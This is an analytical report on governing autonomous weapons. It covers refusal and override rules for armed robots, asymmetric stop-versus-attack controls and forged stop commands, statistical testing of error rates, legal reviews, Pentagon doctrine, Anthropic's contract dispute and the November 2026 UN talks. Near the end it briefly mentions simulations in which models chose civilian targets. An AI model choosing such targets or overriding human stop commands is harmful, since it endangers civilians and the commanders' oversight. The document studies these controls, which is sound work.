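Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose that a machine should check whether a task is feasible, safe, acceptable under legal and ethical norms, and efficient. If it refuses, it has to justify the refusal by showing why no other decision was possible. For a refusal on safety grounds, this means a safety analysis. The person can then supply authorisation and accept liability, and in some cases force the machine to comply:

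| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | There is no food in the house for the sandwich the owner wants |
| It endangers the user | Yes | A surgeon considers a risky operation necessary |
| It endangers others | No | An industrial robot might injure nearby workers |
| It endangers the machine | In an emergency | A passenger orders a robot taxi to drive off-road |
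| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A passenger needs an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency | Another robot will clean the floor later |

An operator can't override a robot's refusal when the order would endanger others. Nearby workers or people in a bus queue haven't consented to the risk, and the operator can't consent for them.

The row on illegal acts would be dangerous in a weapon. A driver who accepts a fine for a U-turn takes on most of the consequences, but an officer who accepts liability for bombing a clinic doesn't make the attack lawful or spare the patients. The row on danger to others would probably still block the attack, but a weapon that applied that row literally would almost never fire, because almost any lawful attack also endangers others. A military version would need a separate row for attacks on protected people,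 with no override.

Slavkovik and colleagues also consider how a machine should decide which orders to examine. It could use a fixed list, start checking when some threshold is reached, or learn from experience which orders cause trouble. The fixed list is the least flexible but the easiest to test. A weapon should check every order to attack, since such orders are always serious. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence of how often such machines would refuse correctly.

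### Making it easier to stop an attack than to start one

The danger of obeying and the danger of refusing depend on the order. If the patrol drone wrongly obeys "hold fire", a launcher usually escapes. If it wrongly obeys "attack", people may die. An asymmetric rule reflects this difference:

**Attack only if an authorised person has permitted it AND every check passes AND no stop command is in force.**

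An officer can stop the drone without giving a reason, and the software can block an attack that the officer wants. Neither can start an attack alone. If the drone detects that the launcher is about to shell friendly troops, it should report this to the officer who ordered it to hold fire, but it must still obey the order.

Designers have to classify orders by their effects, because wording can mislead. "Stop avoiding the village" begins like a stop command but widens what a drone may do, so it needs the same checks as an order to attack. "Stay north of the river" only narrows the mission and should take effect at once.

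Lin and colleagues warn that an enemy could exploit a kill switch. For the patrol drone, authentication limits this risk, and a forged stop that got through would usually just end the mission. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is different, because the crew may die if it falls silent. The chance that a stop command must be genuine before obeying it saves lives on average is:

**Required chance = deaths from obeying a forged stop ÷ (deaths from obeying a forged stop + deaths prevented by obeying a genuine one)**

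Suppose a forged stop to the drone would let a launcher escape and kill two people on average, while a genuine one would save 20 people on a bus. The required chance is 2 ÷ 22, or about 9 percent. If silencing the ship's gun would cost 40 sailors' lives, and a genuine stop would save the four people in a friendly helicopter, it is 40 ÷ 44, or about 91 percent. (All of these figures are invented.)

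Designers should make this calculation beforehand to decide how well to protect the stop command. The weapon should not make it during operation, because overconfident software could reject a genuine stop command as a forgery. On a ship, designers can wire a switch directly to the gun and accept no stop commands by radio. A stop command would still always take effect, but an enemy would have to board the ship to send one. Designers can also let the operator block fire at a single target, which would protect the helicopter while the gun still defended the ship against missiles.

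### Who may override a refusal

The responsibility advisor, which handles human overrides of Arkin's ethical governor, has a similar asymmetry. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that an operator can prevent an attack with something like a big red button marked "don't shoot". If the robot refuses to attack and the operator insists, the system explains the refusal and requires two people to approve the use of the weapon. It also notifies military lawyers, who review the case afterwards.

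Arkin and colleagues would never let the robot itself set aside the laws of war. They might let people do so when facing an "imminent catastrophe", an idea they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. But Walzer insists that the victims still have their rights even when someone overrides them, and that whoever does so bears the guilt.

An override should be able to correct a factual mistake but not set aside a rule. If the drone has mistaken a red advertisement on a launcher's tarpaulin for a red cross, two people with a clearer image could reasonably correct it. If the building really is a working hospital that has kept its legal protection, their approval can't make the attack lawful, and the weapon shouldn't let them override its refusal. Lin and colleagues compare the danger of a rogue officer overriding a robot's programming to that of a rogue officer with nuclear weapons. They call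 for competent officers and procedural safeguards as well as technical ones.

Frequent false refusals would weaken any override procedure. Suppose officers order 1,000 attacks, 20 of which would hit civilians by mistake. The drone's checks catch 80 percent of these, or 16, but also block 5 percent of the 980 lawful attacks, or 49. Only 16 of the 65 refusals, about one in four, are then correct. Officers may learn to expect that a refusal is wrong and approve overrides out of habit:

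| Policy | Mistaken attacks | Lawful attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 20 | 0 |
| Checks without an override | 4 | 49 |
| Careful override, with 90 percent of refusals judged correctly | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Override of every refusal | 20 | 0 |

A careful override allows most of the lawful attacks the robot would otherwise refuse, but it also allows 1.6 more mistaken ones. Requiring two people to approve an override helps only if they judge separately, so at least one should come from outside the team that planned the attack and have access to other evidence. The lawyers' review may discourage abuse, but it happens after the attack and so can't prevent deaths in it.

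### Obedience and the chain of command

Strict obedience has advantages. Commanders can plan only if they can predict what their forces will do, and a robot that second-guesses orders may abandon soldiers who depend on it. An enemy who learns what makes it refuse can protect a weapons store by bringing children into it. Obedience also makes it easier to trace an attack to the person who ordered it. The June 2026 presidential memorandum directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

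A refusal can respect the chain of command. If a general has approved a rule against firing on buses, a drone that refuses a lieutenant's order to fire on one is obeying the general. Refusal conflicts more with the chain of command when a manufacturer adds rules that the armed forces haven't approved, or when a robot learns its own reasons to refuse. Commanders would then have good reason to object, because nobody accountable for the operation would have chosen those limits.

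The objection to making obedience the main aim is that an obedient robot protects civilians only as well as the person giving the orders does. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) argues that obedience is an inadequate basis for governing modern AI systems, partly because people's preferences are incomplete and conflict with one another. Chakraborty proposes a regulated relationship that benefits both humans and AI, with institutions that keep AI systems' actions reversible and open to challenge. The paper's simulations test a mathematical model of society and provide no evidence about weapons. The objection still applies here, because the drone's behaviour could greatly affect the families along the road, who give it no orders.

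Letting the drone act on any moral judgement it makes would be a poor remedy, because its errors could then start attacks as well as prevent them. The asymmetric rule only lets it refuse to attack. This can protect civilians from mistakes and from officers who exceed their authority, but a government that wants to attack civilians can remove the rule.

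## Testing, legal review and investigation of civilian harm

A government that keeps such a rule in its weapons still has to find out whether the rule works. Engineers can test the patrol drone before anyone uses it, but investigators will find some faults only when they visit the places it has attacked.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose engineers show the drone 300 civilian trucks and it never mistakes one for a launcher. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because 300 trials may simply have missed a rare mistake. If p is the chance of an error in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

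**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is called the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

| Trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that the drone errs less than once in 1,000 trucks. If it makes one mistake, they need about 4,700 trials in total, and if it makes two, about 6,300. If they rewrite the software after a mistake, they have a new system and must start counting again.

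A small test will usually miss a rare fault. A drone that errs on average once in 1,000 trucks has a 74 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. If a single mistake means failure, a large test can also reject a good drone. One that errs on average only once in 10,000 trucks has a 26 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 trials.

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a drone that passes 200 civilian trucks on a patrol would have an 18 percent chance of mistaking at least one for a launcher. If 100 drones each flew one such patrol a day, they would make about 20 mistakes a day. To limit the fleet to one mistake every ten days, the army would need an error rate of 1 in 200,000, and showing that would take 600,000 trials without a mistake. Running that many trials with real trucks is impractical, so for rates this low engineers depend on recorded images and simulation.

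### Why the result weakens outside the test range

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the engineers take 100 pictures of each of 30 trucks, they have 3,000 pictures, but a drone that gets one picture of a truck right will probably get the other pictures of that truck right too. In the worst case they have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 10.

It also assumes that the trials resemble the drone's actual work. Suppose the software errs on 0.05 percent of trucks in clear weather and 5 percent in snow. If a tenth of the trucks that the drone meets are in snow, the true error rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 5, or about 0.55 percent. That is about 11 times the rate that engineers would expect if they tested only in clear weather.

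Engineers could test each combination of conditions separately, but every yes-or-no condition they add doubles the number of combinations. Ten such conditions, such as snow, darkness or a tarpaulin over the load, have 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times would take about 3 million trials. In practice, engineers have to guess which combinations are dangerous and concentrate on those.

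Representative testing is harder still against an enemy, because the enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose a certain pattern of branches makes a drone mistake a launcher for a hay cart, but only one launcher in 1,000 has that pattern during testing. The measured error rate from this mistake will be tiny, yet an enemy who discovers the pattern will put those branches on every launcher. A team that tries to fool the drone, as the Marines did with their cardboard box, can find some of these tricks, but failing to find any doesn't put an upper limit on how often a determined enemy will succeed.

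Software updates also weaken the test result, because retraining the recognition software to handle snow may change how it classifies trucks in dust. An easy way to catch such changes is to run the new version on all the recorded images overnight and compare its results with the old version's. But if engineers have corrected the software until it gets every recorded image right, a perfect score on those images is poor evidence of how it will handle new ones, so they need to use some images only for testing.

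Before arming the drone in a new area, the army could fly it there without missiles and record what it would have attacked. This tests it on local trucks in local weather. Someone still has to find out what each truck was. The enemy also may not have begun to hide from the drone, so the test may not show how well it works once they do.

If engineers have tested the relay in the firing circuit by opening it thousands of times, they don't need to repeat those tests after an update to the recognition software, as long as no wire connects the relay to the computer running the software. This is another reason to put the stop command in separate hardware.

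### Legal weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policies.

The reviewing lawyers first check whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, as the Convention on Cluster Munitions bans cluster munitions for its parties. They then ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, which for the patrol drone depends mostly on its missile. It is harder to judge whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a particular military target and limit its effects. For an ordinary missile, lawyers can look at how far it lands from the aim point. For the patrol drone, they also need to know how often it picks the wrong truck, and in what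 surroundings, so their answer depends on the engineers' tests.

No treaty sets an error rate above which an autonomous weapon is unlawful. A lawyer may conclude that the drone is lawful over a desert track but unlawful over a road full of farm traffic, and approve it on the condition that it isn't used over such roads. The officer who draws the drone's boundary then has to be told about that condition. Lawyers approve a type of weapon in advance, so the officer still has to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions for each operation.

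If a software update changes what the drone attacks, the earlier legal approval was for a weapon that behaved differently. It would make sense for the lawyers to specify at the start which changes require another review, such as a new target profile or a retrained recognition model.

States are not generally obliged to publish their weapons reviews, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to a phrase in the draft United Nations text that described measures such as weapons reviews as "in addition to" states' legal obligations. Many states are already legally obliged to conduct these reviews, and the phrase could make them look optional.

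### The senior review in Directive 3000.09

The US directive on autonomy in weapons adds a review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field the weapon. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first review, and the head of acquisition for the second.

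Before development, reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgement and keeps attacks within the intended time and area. They also check for safeguards against failure and tampering, a plan for realistic testing and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need the test results and a full legal review. The directive also calls for repeat tests after changes to the system, to check that the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

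Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. The patrol drone would need the review because it selects which launchers to attack. If it only proposed targets and an officer selected each one, it would count as semi-autonomous, even if the officer approved every proposal after a few seconds. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need.

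This process is sensibly designed because it makes named officials responsible for the weapon before anyone builds thousands of copies. The public doesn't know how many weapons the officials examined, sent back or excused, so it can't judge how well the process works.

President Donald Trump's June 2026 memorandum also required a new version of the directive to take account of AI's rapid development, AP reported. The Pentagon had 90 days, according to Bloomberg News, which put the deadline in September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has reissued the directive, or whether the senior review will remain in its present form. The 2023 version is the latest whose contents are public.

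### A new targeting doctrine and a planned command

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used for the Patriot system, humans would move from approving actions towards vetoing them. The planners add that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

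The same document warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice, while the passage about complete autonomy concerns the future. The official's assurance may therefore not hold later.

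Some targeting experts who spoke to Bloomberg wanted to add an automated check, in which software would compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. Such a check might have revealed the discrepancy that the targeting database missed for the school in Minab.

The Pentagon also plans a new headquarters for drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a one-page memo of 30 November. Hegseth had announced the command two months earlier and put a team called Project Agincourt in charge of creating it. The memo set these dates:

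| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers, according to the memo.

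The command's approved mission is to integrate the forces and industry so that they "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The mission as Vincent quotes it doesn't mention testing or civilians, but a mission statement is too short to show what the command will neglect. Many of the command's drones will have human pilots.

An army that buys cheap drones by the thousand can afford to crash some in trials, which it could never do with a large aircraft. But the appeal of these drones is that manufacturers can change them in weeks as the enemy adapts, and testing may not keep up. If a trial of 3,000 trucks takes two months and new software arrives every month, each version will be out of date before its test ends.

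### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has refused to let its military customer alone judge their reliability. Its tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Bloomberg News reports that the military used them in operations against Iran. The company wanted its contract to bar their use in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans.

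Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better models and good test results could eventually overturn the first claim, because it is about current technology, but the second could remain true even if the weapons were very reliable.

According to AP, the Pentagon replied that Anthropic must allow any use the Pentagon considers lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

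AP's report on the June memorandum described the case as an ongoing dispute and mentioned no settlement or ruling. The case's status since then is unclear.

Manufacturers and governments both have a reasonable point about who should decide. A manufacturer has seen its model fail in ways a customer may not know about. In simulations, models that know the law of war still chose civilian targets, which supports the manufacturer's caution, although those simulations didn't include Claude. But elected governments are responsible for national defence, and a commander can't make plans that depend on a supplier who may object to a lawful operation.

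The Pentagon's standard of lawful use may also rule out more than it seems to. If a model can't distinguish launchers from farm trucks, using it to select targets on a busy road would be unlawful anyway. The contract term matters when the Pentagon and the manufacturer disagree about the model's reliability, because the manufacturer's judgement then prevails. Since the Pentagon says a human is always in the loop, the restriction on weapons should have little effect on it today, but it would have more in the future that the April doctrine describes.

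Independent tests could narrow this disagreement. The company and the Pentagon could agree on the task, the surroundings and the maximum acceptable error rate before the trials, and let an outside laboratory keep the test images secret. The tests would not settle whether there are moral reasons for a human to make the final decision.

### How an investigation changes the next weapon

Suppose the patrol drone has killed the farmer with the irrigation pipe, and its log records a destroyed launcher. The army may learn of the mistake from his family, a hospital, a journalist or a later satellite image. An investigator has to match the report to a particular strike, secure the drone's log and video, and find out what was on the truck.

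The cause determines the remedy:

| What the investigator finds | What should change |
|---|---|
| The pipe looked like launch tubes in infrared | The target profile and training pictures, followed by new tests |
| The drone's map contained an old entry | The entry, and others from the same source |
| The officer had five seconds to review the target | The number of drones per officer, or the time before launch |
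| The strike was deliberate | The people in command, and perhaps criminal charges |

After correcting the profile, engineers should add the farmer's truck to a permanent set of test cases that they run on every new version. They should also look for similar cases, such as trucks carrying timber or scaffolding poles. Otherwise the software may stop attacking trucks that carry irrigation pipe but still attack builders' trucks.

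A single investigation can reveal a fault, but an army needs many to learn whether its forecasts of harm are systematically wrong. If it predicted 100 deaths across 200 strikes and investigators count 150, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the casualty factors or population tables are probably too low. If it predicted 8 deaths and investigators count 12, chance alone would produce a count at least that high about 11 percent of the time. Both calculations treat the deaths as independent, but people often die in groups, so the army needs still more data before it changes its method.

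Investigators also need an idea of how many incidents they have missed. One method compares two lists that people compiled separately. Suppose the military has recorded 40 incidents of civilian harm and a human rights group has recorded 60, with 24 on both lists:

**Estimated total = 40 × 60 ÷ 24 = 100**

The military found 24 of the group's 60 incidents, or 40 percent, so its 40 incidents are probably about 40 percent of the total, which would be 100. The two lists contain 76 different incidents, so by this estimate both missed another 24. This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. But both lists tend to include famous strikes and miss those in remote villages, so the true total is probably higher.

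### The 2022 plan and the cuts to its staff

In August 2022, a year after a mistaken US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which aimed to make learning from such harm routine. Commands would study how civilians live in an area before an operation, guard against misidentification, report harm in a standard form, and keep the results in a common data system. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would collect lessons and help commands apply them.

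Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, cites an unreleased Pentagon report showing that the centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and expected to be fully operational by the end of that year. Instead it ended the year with nine staff, seven of them civilians and two military. Two defence officials confirmed in July 2026 that the number had not changed. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records.

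Before the cuts, the centre had given basic training to 212 people from military commands, intelligence agencies, the State Department and other bodies. The officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments until the Defense Department pushed him out, said that it now has little or no influence on operations and that the Pentagon keeps it mainly to claim compliance with the law. He may well be right about the influence, since nine people can't advise every command, but his account of the motive is harder to verify.

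The Pentagon defends its record by saying it has strengthened the rules. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg News that the April doctrine has an "enhanced focus" on mitigating civilian harm and draws on several years of exercises and other lessons. That answer addresses doctrine, but not who will carry out the work with less than a quarter of the centre's former staff.

The plan relies partly on AI, and the centre has been developing an assistant to speed up its assessments. Such a tool could help search strike logs, translate witness reports and group accounts of the same incident. If the centre's workload stayed the same as before, each of the nine staff would have to handle more than four times as many cases.

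The danger is in letting the assistant reject reports. Suppose it screens 1,000 reports, 100 of them true, and dismisses 800 false ones and 20 true ones. This would save a lot of work, but the army would never investigate those 20 cases unless somebody looked at the dismissed reports. A person who checked 100 of the dismissed reports at random would have a better than 90 percent chance of finding at least one true report. The centre would also need old cases with known answers to test the assistant, and a database of past records would have been the obvious source.

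### Whether these offices reduce harm

No published data appear to show that the centre reduced the number of civilians killed or injured. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Turse that the centre had "minimal time to show value" before the cuts. The Minab strike came after the cuts, but one strike can't show what a larger staff would have prevented, especially as the outdated database entry was years old. The officials who blamed the strike partly on cuts to civilian protection staff had seen the internal investigation, so their opinion deserves some weight, but it concerns only one case.

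The best related evidence comes from Lewis's work on Afghanistan, where civilian casualties fell after the NATO-led force changed how it planned operations. This supports the methods that the 2022 plan tried to spread, but it is not evidence for the centre itself.

Even good records of civilian deaths can show the wrong trend if the share of deaths detected changes. Suppose 100 civilians die in the first year and the army detects 30 percent of the deaths. In the second year, 80 die, but a new office detects 60 percent. The official count rises from 30 to 48, although the real number fell by a fifth. Closing the office could then lower the official count even if more people died.

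A convincing study would compare similar commands that introduced the measures at different times. It would need the number and type of strikes, the forecasts made before each strike, and death counts made by people outside the military. Researchers could then calculate deaths per strike instead of relying on totals, which depend mostly on how intense the war was. The Pentagon would have to preserve and share the records, and the loss of the database makes that less likely.

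The lack of proof is a weak reason to cut such an office, because the government stopped the work before anyone could measure its effect. The lack of proof is also a reason for supporters not to promise a specific number of lives saved.

### The United Nations talks in November 2026

In national reviews and investigations, each state judges itself. A treaty could require all its members to meet the same standard. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols for different weapons. The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next.

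日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the final document that the United Nations disarmament office posted. A group of government experts will write an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it will be binding. The instrument will set out how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put that law into practice. The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028.

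This goes further than the group's previous mandate, quoted in a report by the CCW (2025), which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The group finished those elements in September, and the November conference endorsed them. They include a responsible human chain of command, measures against automation bias, and a statement that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. They don't cover a weapon if the people who plan or carry out the attack determine the specific target and the timing.

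The main question is still open. The experts must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. They must also consider whether the law needs any new rules or only a clearer statement of existing ones. The proposals before the conference had been much further apart:

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
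| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The other six states were Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). In October, 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained,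 including China.

The United States argued in its working paper that states can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair, since ratification takes years, but states are also free to ignore a non-binding document. Autonomy may protect civilians when used in particular weapons, and a treaty could still ban others.

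Russia's position is harder to establish, because the final document doesn't name the states that objected. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty. In this account, Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and on the last night its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. At about two in the morning, the draft still had states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

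Other reports are consistent with this account but do not confirm all of it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president said only that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Cyprus Mail also attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition and reports that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

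The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. 日本時事新聞 reports its complaint that the experts merely confirmed general principles of existing law and did not agree on what to prohibit or restrict. The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, in addition to the limits and the ban on targeting people that it had already proposed. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support, but the experts' final text did not include it. Such a ban would depend on testing, because someone would have to set a standard for how well users must be able to predict a weapon's behaviour, and show that a particular weapon meets it.

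The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. That is formally true, but the experts work by consensus, so any member state can block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028, as it could have in 2026.

Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would not need Russian or American consent, and could restore the prohibitions removed from the draft in Geneva. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and several of the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. A protocol to the convention would also bind only the states that accepted it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 members had accepted the 1995 protocol that bans blinding laser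 weapons.

The experts meet next from 1 to 5 March 2027. Until states agree on stronger rules, whether anyone tests, reviews or investigates an autonomous weapon will depend mainly on the government that uses it and the obligations that government has already accepted.
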